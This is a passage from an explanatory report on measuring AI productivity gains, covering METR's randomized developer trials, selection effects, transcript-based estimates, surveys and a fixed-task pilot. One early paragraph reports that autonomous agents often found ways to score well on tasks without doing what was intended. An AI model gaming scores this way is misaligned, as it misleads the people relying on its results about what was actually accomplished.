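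The need for a clear answer also affects which jobs benchmarks include. Sun and colleagues would accept a task that asks the agent to reproduce an existing role-playing game, because a program can compare the two versions. They would reject one that asks for a new game with monsters, because there is nothing to compare it with. Their benchmark is harder than most, but it still leaves out work in which the main difficulty is deciding what a good result would be. Models reportedly did badly when METR had them design new tests of AI, perhaps partly because they had no existing standard to work toward, though designing tests may simply be harder.

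The dozen or so projects that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed show the same pattern. Agents kept long programming projects coherent when the scaffold was good. They were much weaker at work that depends on looking at a screen, where they could only manage tasks ten to a hundred times shorter than in text. When they ran entirely on their own, they often found ways to score well without doing what the task intended, and a project's success often depended on whether a person stepped in.

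One finished compiler shows that AI agents can build one, but gives little evidence of how often attempts would fail. Often only the people who ran an experiment describe it, and they may have helped the agent past obstacles, which can make it hard to separate its work from theirs.

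## The early-2025 trial that found developers slower with AI

Benchmarks, even those based on whole jobs, score what an agent produces by itself. Most people who use AI at work still do part of the job, so their gain also depends on how fast they would have been without it and how long they spend directing and checking it. METR measured that gain in a randomized trial with experienced programmers between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that the programmers took 19% longer on a task when METR allowed them to use AI.

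### How the trial worked

METR recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects. Of the 51 who filled in a survey, METR chose about 20, and 16 remained after several dropped out. Most had more than ten years of software engineering experience. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and included scikit-learn, the Haskell compiler GHC, stdlib and hypothesis. METR later took the 18 tasks for its review of agent-written code from the last two. It paid the developers $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do.

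Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split long ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They then estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip for each task determined whether they could use AI on it.

If the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. If it did not, they could use a search engine but no generative AI, not even code autocomplete. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands, usually with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR provided subscriptions and trained the developers until they could have Cursor's agent edit a file in their own project and then undo the change.

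The developers did the tasks in any order they chose and usually recorded their screens. They submitted each result as a pull request, which another contributor typically reviewed and might ask them to change. The developers then reported how long they had actively worked on the task before the first review and how long on changes afterwards, excluding time spent waiting for a reviewer.

For example, stdlib's function for splitting text into sentences returned a separate sentence for every extra punctuation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!". The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. After the coin flip, the developer had to work without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes, with no changes after review.

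The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The average task took two hours.

### Why METR fixed the tasks before the coin flip

Random assignment keeps the comparison from partly measuring differences between the tasks. If the developers had chosen when to use AI, they would probably have used it on the tasks that suited it best.

METR also wanted the developers to define each task before they knew whether they could use AI, because AI can change how much code or how many PRs the same work produces. Someone with an agent may write longer code for the same feature or split one change into three PRs, which would count as higher productivity in a study that measures lines of code or PRs. Becker and colleagues list three earlier field studies that used such measures, and all three found that AI increased output.

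The trial's own data contain an example of this problem. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast a task would take. The increase may be due to chance, since one this large or larger would occur about one time in six even if AI had no effect. But a study that measured productivity in lines of code would have estimated a large gain, even though the tasks took longer with AI.

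### Nineteen percent slower

The trial measures the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, S is 119/100 − 1, or +19%. The first average covers every task on which developers were allowed to use AI, even if they chose not to. In the recordings that METR analyzed, developers prompted no AI model on 16.4% of these tasks.

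METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the change in completion time with AI. The trial is compatible with a task that takes 100 minutes without AI taking 102 to 139 minutes with it. The slowdown in this setting could be large or almost nothing, but even a 10% time saving would be hard to reconcile with the data.

A simple comparison of the two averages gives a much larger slowdown, 34%. By chance, the tasks with AI were somewhat harder. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for those tasks and 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

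log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. α sets the general level, δ measures how strongly actual times follow the forecasts, and ε is everything else that affects the time. For two tasks with the same forecast, the time with AI is e^β times the time without it. The estimate of β is about 0.174, and e^0.174 is 1.19, which gives the 19% slowdown.

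The difference in difficulty explains part of the gap between 34% and 19%. If times rise in proportion to forecasts, correcting for it lowers the slowdown to about 22%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the use of logarithms, which gives a few very long tasks less weight than a simple average does.

### What everyone expected

Before the trial ended, METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict its result. METR told the experts about the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and paid most of them up to $50 depending on their accuracy. The table gives all the estimates for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

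| Estimate | Change in completion time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

Most surprisingly, after weeks of using the tools on their own projects, the developers still thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Tasks with AI took about one and a half times as long as that implies (119 minutes instead of 80 for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI).

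METR considers this gap a firmer result than the slowdown. In a post about how it presented the trial, METR notes that the slowdown's confidence interval comes close to zero but stays far from all the forecasts, and that the gap seems likely to appear in more settings than the slowdown. METR considered leading with the gap, partly because readers might conclude from the slowdown that AI tools are useless. It led with the slowdown because it trusted the measurement, and because playing down a result that conflicted with its own views would mislead people if those views were wrong.

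The developers overestimated how much AI would help overall, but they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They also knew roughly where AI would help more. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew steadily as the savings they expected shrank.

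Developers could easily make this mistake because they do each task only once and never learn how long it would have taken the other way. The 20% also comes from a single survey question at the end of the study, which asked for one number covering all the tasks. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and writing the code by hand. Forgetting an hour like that would lead a developer to overestimate how much time AI saved.

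Developers may also have mistaken lower effort for speed. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. Sean Goedecke, a programmer who blogged about the trial, argues that when he is too tired to fix a bug himself, giving it to an agent is better than getting nothing done, even if the agent is slow. The trial would not capture this benefit because it measured only how long developers worked on each task.

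### Where the time went

METR had people label 143 hours of the screen recordings, about 29% of the developers' total working time, in steps of around ten seconds. They sorted the footage into 27 activities, such as reading code, running tests, writing a prompt and waiting for the AI's answer. METR then discarded recordings that were broken, involved cheating, or had a length more than 20% off the time the developer had reported. This left 84 hours from 74 tasks, 44 of them with AI allowed.

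With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time and waiting about 4%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and waiting would take about 16 minutes, close to the 19 that AI added in total. AI saved time on writing and searching, but prompting, reviewing, waiting and idle time together added more time than AI saved.

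These shares are approximate. METR labeled the shorter recordings first, and many developers did not record the small changes they made after a review. Both could distort the estimates of how developers spent their time on longer tasks.

### Twenty-one possible causes

Becker and colleagues listed 21 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown and checked each using the recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between subsets of tasks.

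| Evidence | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Suggests that the cause contributed (5) | Over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Mixed or missing (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unusual tasks; AI widening the scope of tasks; the order of tasks; bias in who took part; choosing ease over speed; poor first drafts of PRs; below-average skill with AI; waiting for AI; weak elicitation |
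| Suggests that the cause did not contribute (6) | An unfamiliar editor; cheating or not using AI; unfinished tasks; the way METR measured time; the statistical method; outdated models |

They call this analysis speculative, because the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately. But the five causes in the first row help explain an otherwise odd result. Developers could stop using AI whenever it wasted their time, so allowing it should never have slowed them down if they had judged it correctly, but they were too optimistic about it and kept using it.

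Unreliable output is the most direct cause of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's AI suggestions. All of them had to modify AI-written code, 56% said they often made major changes to it, and 75% read every line. If the success rate p in the earlier formula, c/T − p, is 44%, a developer loses time whenever prompting, waiting and checking take more than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand. This calculation overstates the AI's benefit because it treats every accepted suggestion as finished.

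Familiarity with the work lowers T, the time it takes by hand. If the AI's attempt succeeds half the time and takes 30 minutes to request and check, a newcomer who would need 120 minutes by hand saves 25% on average (30/120 − 0.5). A maintainer who would need 45 minutes takes 17% longer on average (30/45 − 0.5), although the AI is equally good in both cases. In the second half of the trial, METR had developers rate how well they knew each type of task, and AI slowed them more on the types they knew well. Several also said that AI helped most with unfamiliar work. One developer, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code), estimated that AI had saved him three hours on them.

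The remaining two causes concern the codebase. Some developers found that AI performed worse in large, complicated projects, where it made unrelated changes that they had to find and remove. Others described unwritten knowledge, such as the need to keep an odd-looking line so that old data still works. One said that AI behaved like a new contributor who does not know where in the code to make a change.

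Of these five causes, only unreliable output clearly reflects the models' ability, and even that depends partly on how much context they had about the project. Unwritten knowledge is context the models lacked, over-optimism is a problem with how people used the tool, and familiarity means that the developers were already fast without it. The trial supports the skeptics' claim that high scores need not carry over to real work, but it does not settle whether the models or the conditions in which they were used were responsible.

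### A small and selected group

Critics have questioned almost every part of the design. The trial had only 16 developers, so a few people have a large effect on the average. Five developers contributed 112 of the 246 tasks, and another contributed two. About three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, and the rest were faster.

The interval of +2% to +39% mainly reflects chance variation between tasks. Becker and colleagues also calculated an interval that accounts for the choice of developers, by repeatedly resampling developers and then their tasks. It was somewhat wider, and because the original starts at only 2%, it may well include zero. So the slowdown is better established for these 16 people than for experienced developers in general.

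The people and tasks were not a random sample either. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a participant admits to holding back important or daunting tasks because the coin flip might have ruled out AI. The same developer did not submit large, open-ended projects because they were hard to describe as neat tasks, though AI might have saved more time on them. These omissions would make AI look less useful than it was. Becker and colleagues had also worried that heavy users of AI might refuse to take part at all, but found no sign of this during recruitment. After the study, though, one developer said he was unlikely to join another because he did not want to do half of his work without AI. In METR's next experiment, which began in August 2025, this problem became so common that METR called the results unreliable.

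### Experience with Cursor

Many readers suspected that the developers did not know how to use the tools. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the programmer Simon Willison points out that 56% of them had never used Cursor. He thinks AI tools take much longer to learn than most people expect, and that the trial mainly measured developers who were still learning. He also notes that the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI.

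Willison quotes a reply from Nate Rush, who led the study with Joel Becker. Rush argues that inexperience with AI tools does not explain why the results differ from those of earlier studies, since some of those studies found gains among developers with no more experience. More than 90% of the participants had already used language models, and most had used VS Code, the editor on which Cursor is based. The outside experts knew how little experience some participants had with Cursor and still expected large time savings. Rush accepts that some skills may come only after hundreds of hours, which the trial could not test. But people who rely on AI for that long may also get worse at working without it, he adds, and AI would then appear to save more time only because they had become slower without it.

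The trial's data give little support to either side. The slowdown stays about the same when METR excludes up to each developer's first eight AI tasks, and it shows no clear trend over the first 50 hours of Cursor use. The evidence for a benefit after 50 hours weakened after publication, when a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduces the estimated time saving for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

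### Self-reported times and the choice of regression

Developers who misjudge how much time AI saves might also misreport how long they worked. METR checked this by comparing reported times with the length of the recordings. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 24% using reported times and 25% using the recordings. The developers' misjudgment therefore did not come from misreporting the time on individual tasks.

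Another weakness is that about one task in nine had not been reviewed when the study ended. For those tasks, METR filled in the average time developers spent on changes after review, which was 15 minutes with AI and nine without. To test how much this mattered, METR assumed an hour of such work for the unreviewed tasks in one group and none in the other, then the reverse. The slowdown ranged from 14% to 23%.

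The regression drew criticism because it assumes that AI multiplies the time for every task by the same factor and that everything else affecting the time is unrelated to whether the developer could use AI. The second assumption may be false because developers chose the order of their tasks after they knew the results of the coin flips. If they did the tasks without AI first, while they were fresh, tiredness would lengthen the AI tasks and the regression would count this as an effect of AI. One task can also make the next easier, which statisticians call interference, for example when both involve the same part of the code.

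Becker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of order. No developer reported choosing the order in this way, but the researchers could not rule it out because they could not observe the developers' whole working day. The assumption of a single factor matters less. If AI helps some developers and hinders others, the regression still gives an average of the two, and adding a separate baseline for each developer barely changes the result. A simple comparison of averages gives a slowdown of 34%, so the regression made the headline figure smaller. METR has published the data and code, so critics can try their own methods.

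Other checks left the result much the same. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were 24% slower with it, so the switch to Cursor is unlikely to be the cause. In 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed, METR found three cases of developers using it anyway, at least one of which seemed accidental. Such cheating would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any effect. METR assigned 25 early tasks by a different random method, and excluding them gives a slowdown of 20%.

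### What the trial does not show

Newman (2025) argues in *Not So Fast* that the setting favored people over the AI tools of the time. The projects were old and large, many had strict style rules, and the developers knew them extremely well. Becker and colleagues largely agree, listing familiarity and project size among five likely causes of the slowdown. They say their results are consistent with large time savings for developers who start a small new project or work on code they don't know.

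The researchers state that they are not claiming their 16 developers represent most programmers, or that AI fails to speed up people in other occupations. The tasks were shorter than much of these developers' usual work and excluded reviewing other people's PRs and discussing designs. Better prompts or scaffolds might have saved time with the same models, since a typical Cursor session used only a few thousand tokens. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4, so the results may not apply to later models.

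### How a slowdown fits with high benchmark scores

The tension between the trial's result and benchmark scores was especially uncomfortable for METR, which had recently reported that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. Several differences between the two measurements reduce this tension.

METR's 50% time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about one hour, while the tasks in the trial took two hours on average. Even if the model did as well in these projects as on METR's own tests, it would fail on more than half of the typical tasks, and a developer would have to notice and recover from each failure.

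The standard of success was also different. METR says its time horizons cover software tasks that a program can score, and it regrets not making this clearer because many people took them to apply to all tasks. In the trial, a task counted as complete when the code was ready for the project to merge. METR's later review of 18 of these tasks showed that code that passes the tests can still be far from ready to merge.

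Benchmarks also test whether a model can do a task at all, whereas the trial compared experts using AI with similar experts working without it. A model with no knowledge of a project can score well on tasks written for someone equally new to it. Its benchmark score could therefore be accurate even if the model doesn't help someone who has worked on the code for five years.

This difference also gives trials an advantage in measuring progress. A measure of how much faster people work can keep rising after models reach a benchmark's maximum score, according to a summary of one of Becker's talks by the conference AI Engineer. Becker and colleagues expected that this measure might soon rise even among maintainers of large projects if models kept improving. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably saving developers more time than in early 2025, but it had only weak evidence of how much.

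## Measuring developers' speed once most of them rely on AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, two months after the one that had found experienced programmers 19% slower with AI. The new trial had more developers and newer tools. When METR published the results in February 2026, it warned that they did not reliably show how much AI was helping. A growing share of developers would not join a study that barred them from using AI for half of their work, and many who joined did not submit the tasks for which they most wanted it.

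### The second experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 open-source projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The median developer had ten years of experience. As in the first trial, a random draw decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. By then, many open-source developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

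| Group | Change in completion time | Confidence interval | A 100-minute task with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. The evidence of a change between the trials is stronger. By a rough calculation from the intervals, the difference between +19% and −18% is a little over twice its standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce. But the first figure comes from sixteen developers and the second from the ten who returned, and the six who didn't may have differed from the rest.

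The new recruits gained little from AI, and less than the returning developers did, but the gap between the two groups is only about one standard error and may be due to chance. The first trial suggested that AI helps least when developers know a large project thoroughly, so the recruits, who came from smaller and newer projects, should have gained more.

### Who and what stayed out

METR's main worry is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks that enter a study differ from those that stay out. Randomization within the trial does not correct for differences from the people and tasks that never entered it.

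Some developers stayed out of the second trial. One participant in the first was torn about returning, because they wanted to help update the data but also really liked using AI. Another developer, who did take part, compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR concludes that the trial was missing the developers who expected the most from AI. Those developers probably also gain more from it to some extent, though the first trial showed that high expectations don't guarantee large gains.

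Others took part but withheld tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The share of tasks withheld is unknown. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI saves 90% of the time on such tasks, so leaving them out removes the cases in which AI helps most.

Lower pay probably made both problems worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. For the developer with the 20-hour task, being assigned to work without AI means 18 extra hours, which would have earned $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one. METR thinks rising expectations of AI matter more than the pay cut, but the trials still differ in pay as well as in dates and tools.

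Some of the developers who stayed were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose a developer forecasts two hours for each of two tasks. Without AI, the developer finishes one in an hour and gives up on the other after more than six. Only the one-hour task enters the data, so working without AI looks faster than it is. Correcting for the forecasts doesn't help here, because both tasks had the same forecast.

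Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do something unrelated during the 50 minutes in between. The developer could record that task as taking ten minutes or an hour. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for people who run several agents at once, and the error can be in either direction.

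Some developers told METR that code quality, or the amount of documentation and testing, differed depending on whether they had AI. If AI leads people to write more tests in the same time, or to accept worse code, the trial doesn't capture the difference.

METR believes its estimates are, on balance, a likely lower bound on the time AI saves. It notes that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. METR bases its belief that AI was helping more by early 2026 on conversations with participants rather than on the trial's data.

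### How much withheld tasks can hide

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, but the developer withholds those three from the trial. Even a trial with no other flaws would then measure a saving of only 5%. The true saving is 21.5%, because all ten tasks would take 1,000 minutes by hand and 7 × 95 + 3 × 40 = 785 minutes with AI.

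In general, the true saving is

(1 − w)·s + w·h

where s is the saving on tasks in the trial, h is the saving on withheld tasks, and w is the withheld tasks' share of the total time by hand. The answer is very sensitive to w. If the developer had withheld only one of the three, and the other two had entered the trial, the trial would have reported about 17%, much closer to the truth. If the three withheld tasks had each taken 300 minutes by hand, w would be 56% and the true saving 36%, while the trial still reported 5%. METR's surveys reveal neither w nor h, so the data can't supply the correction.

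Someone writing as TFD reanalysed METR's published data on the tasks that entered the trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (March 2026) and found an average time saving of 6% across all developers. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help, as they had in the first trial. Withholding such tasks would therefore make the measured saving too small, which is the bias METR suspects.

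But 12% is not a large saving for tasks on which people expected to gain an hour or more. If the withheld tasks were like these and made up 30% of the work, the true average would be about 8%, only slightly above 6%. The true average could be much higher only if the withheld tasks were far more favorable to AI than the best of those submitted, and the example of the developer with the 20-hour task suggests that some were.

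TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a statistical model that pulls extreme results toward the average because each person did only a limited number of tasks. The largest individual saving was 25%. TFD then estimated an overall saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the upper end of those observed. TFD describes this as a rough exercise that deliberately produces a high estimate. The one-hour cutoff also favors a higher estimate, since TFD chose it after finding that such cutoffs produced larger differences. The analysis gives no margins of error.

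### How AI changes the choice of tasks

Even a trial that nobody refused to join would miss an important effect of AI. People who have it do different work, because some tasks become quick enough to be worth doing. In May, METR (2026) distinguished three kinds of "uplift", its word for the gain from AI, that people often treat as one. They are the gain on tasks people did before they had AI, the gain on tasks they choose now, and the gain in the value of what they produce.

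METR's example is an engineer who works eight hours a day and, with or without AI, spends half that time writing documents and half writing pull requests. A document or a pull request takes an hour by hand. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents.

| Day's work | Time without AI | Time with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 hours | 6 hours | 33% |
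| With AI: 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 12 hours | 8 hours | 50% |

The gain here is the increase in work done per hour. It is equivalent to completing the old tasks in 25% less time and the new ones in 33% less.

Under simple assumptions, the gain in value always lies between these two figures. Before AI, the engineer could have written eight pull requests but didn't, presumably because the extra four weren't worth half a day. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, AI raises it by 41%.

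The gap between the three measures widens as AI gets better. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI, and a document still takes an hour, the gain is 67% on the tasks developers chose before AI, 124% in the value of their work, and 200% on the tasks they choose with AI. An engineer could truthfully report any of the three. Their order depends on people knowing how much AI helps them and choosing their tasks accordingly, and the developers in METR's first trial did not know how much it helped them.

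METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from his own workplace, such as building a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. These might take days by hand, so AI saves an enormous amount of time on them, but nobody would have done them without it.

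The same problem affects estimates based on how people use chatbots. METR discusses a study by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of the tasks in the US government's catalogue of occupations, weighted by wages. They estimated that Claude cuts the time for those tasks by 80%, which implies a productivity rise of around 17%. But a catalogue entry such as preparing memos covers many different jobs, and people may bring Claude only the ones it does quickly. If so, the 80% saving doesn't apply to the whole entry, and the 17% estimate is too high.

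The tasks in METR's trials fall somewhere between those developers would do without AI and those they would do with it, because developers chose them without knowing whether they would have AI. In the second trial, some developers reported attempting different kinds of tasks now that they had agents, so the tasks in the data may not match what they would have done in either situation.

### Estimating time from records of finished work

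If developers won't work without AI, researchers can instead estimate how long the developers' AI-assisted work would have taken by hand. Amy Deng of METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of METR's technical staff generated in January 2026.

Deng used GPT-4o to shorten each transcript while keeping the code changes, then used GPT-5 to estimate from the result how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful output. She told GPT-5 to exclude failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. She estimated the time each person actually spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. The savings factor is the estimated time without AI divided by the estimated time with it.

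The speedup factor ranged from about 1.5 for one staff member to about 13 for another. The trials measured change in completion time, and on that measure these factors are −33% and −92%. The returning developers' −18% corresponds to a factor of only 1.2.

Most of the likely errors make the transcripts look better than the trial:

- People use Claude Code when they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out the rest of their work. Someone with a factor of 4 for half of the day and no gain in the other half has an overall factor of 2.5.
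- Many of the tasks would not otherwise exist. Deng looked at eight pull requests by one colleague, who would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand.
- GPT-5 usually gave longer times than people did. Deng had only 34 human estimates to compare, and GPT-5's were on average within a factor of two to three of them. When several staff estimated their own savings for a few days, all of their answers were lower than the transcripts implied.

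The ten-minute windows may add another error. A developer who spends half an hour reading the agent's code without typing anything adds nothing to the measured time with AI, and reviewing was one of the main demands on developers' time in METR's first trial. But one short message counts as ten full minutes.

Deng therefore treats the factors as a soft upper limit on the true gain. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others ran between 1.1 and 1.5. METR's first trial had developers work on one task at a time, so it may have missed a real advantage of agents. But a second or third agent may mostly do less important work.

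Epoch AI adapted the method to public data on 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex. It looked for days on which one person merged more work than anyone could do without AI, which doesn't require knowing how long the person worked. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read every merged pull request and estimated the hours an experienced engineer would need without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and spread it evenly over the days on which the contributor had saved changes for that pull request.

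| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of work by hand | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI's headline comparison is between 2% and 8% of days, but the 2% represents only two days. The clearer change came after the end of 2025, when the share rose from about 1% to 8% in six months. Even in the latest quarter, contributors merged less than 12 hours' worth of work on three out of four days.

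These figures depend on the models' time estimates, which are unreliable in absolute terms. The three models ranked pull requests by size in much the same order, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The trend is more reliable than the level because the same models made the estimates every quarter, though it would be misleading if AI had made the code longer without making it more useful. Epoch AI also could not check how it divided hours between days. An engineer who worked on a change for a week and saved it all on Friday would appear to have done the week's work that day.

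As with the transcripts, Epoch AI regards the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. The contributors build a coding agent for a living, so they probably use such tools more than most programmers do.

### What developers think they gain

Surveys avoid having to reconstruct task times, but they rely on people knowing how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent said tasks took a third of the time with AI. The median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question.

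METR asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first and last answers should be reciprocals, since someone who produces half as much value without AI needs about twice as long to match it. The answers deviated noticeably from this, which suggests that people found it hard to think about value consistently.

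Task substitution would produce this kind of gap between speed and value, but METR had expected a larger one. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up a tenth of the working week, the academic's overall speed factor rises to 3.9 with no gain on anything else, and the research may be hardly any better.

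Respondents also estimated past and future gains in value, giving factors of 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure can be checked against METR's first trial, which was running at the time. Developers in that trial had forecast about the same gain in speed, a factor of 1.3, but AI slowed them down. The survey's 2025 estimate therefore matches what people believed in early 2025, and that belief was wrong for the one group whose work METR timed.

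If respondents in 2026 overstated their speed as much as those developers did, by a factor of about 1.5, their reported threefold speedup would really be twofold. Dividing the value figures by the same factor gives 0.9 to 1.3, which ranges from a small loss to a gain of about a third. There is no reason to expect the error to have stayed the same, since people had another year to learn the tools, but the calculation shows how much of the reported gain could be overstatement.

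The survey has other limitations. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. METR leans toward thinking that knowing its earlier results made them more accurate, but it acknowledges that this could also have made them too pessimistic. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

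People clearly value these tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its researchers would trade a median of 30% of their team's computing power, or in a separate question 40% of its staff, to keep coding agents for three months. These trades were hypothetical, and the answers could reflect a large gain in productivity or people having grown used to easier work.

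Self-reported gains have since grown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model in October 2026 rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which was examining the company at the time, treated these informal polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the whole company.

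### Trials without a group that gives up AI

No controlled trial published since mid-2026 appears to compare developers working with AI to those working without it. Kwa wrote in July that developers had come to prefer AI so strongly that METR could not run such a trial.

METR had already considered several ways around the problem. It could run short, intensive experiments at higher pay to make participants more willing to follow the rules. It could assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none, which would give them less reason to withhold particular tasks. But someone who refuses to give up AI for half of their work is unlikely to risk giving it up entirely, and a trial that compares 57 people is much less precise than one that compares 800 tasks. METR could also give everyone the same task, so that nobody chooses what to submit.

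In a pilot published on 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, METR gave every participant eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

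Nobody had to work without AI, so this design removes the main reason for developers to refuse. It also bears directly on the skeptics' claim that usefulness rises more slowly than scores, because it measures two models in the same way with people doing the work. The newer model was much more useful, but this was a single task. The task also suits agents unusually well, since an agent can time the script after every change and immediately see whether it helped. METR publishes such notes with less review than its main research.

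The pilot doesn't supply the missing comparison with work done by hand, so any estimate of how much Fable 5 sped people up depends on what one assumes about Opus 4.6. If people using Opus 4.6 worked 1.2 times as fast as they would have without AI, those using Fable 5 worked about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead slowed them down as much as the early-2025 tools slowed METR's first group, Fable 5 made them only about 1.5 times as fast.

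## Trials in medicine and laboratory biology

The gap between benchmark scores and real-world results in software could have causes specific to programming, such as unwritten project rules or experts who already work fast. Medicine and laboratory biology can help test that explanation, because models also do very well on expert exams in those fields. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study in which Google's Gemini answered 97.4% of US medical licensing questions correctly, where about 60% is enough to pass. OpenAI's GPT scored 88.0% on open-ended health conversations meant to resemble real ones.

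### Members of the public with ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people without medical training could use LLMs' medical knowledge. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, first released the study as a preprint in 2025. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on what the patient in each should do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

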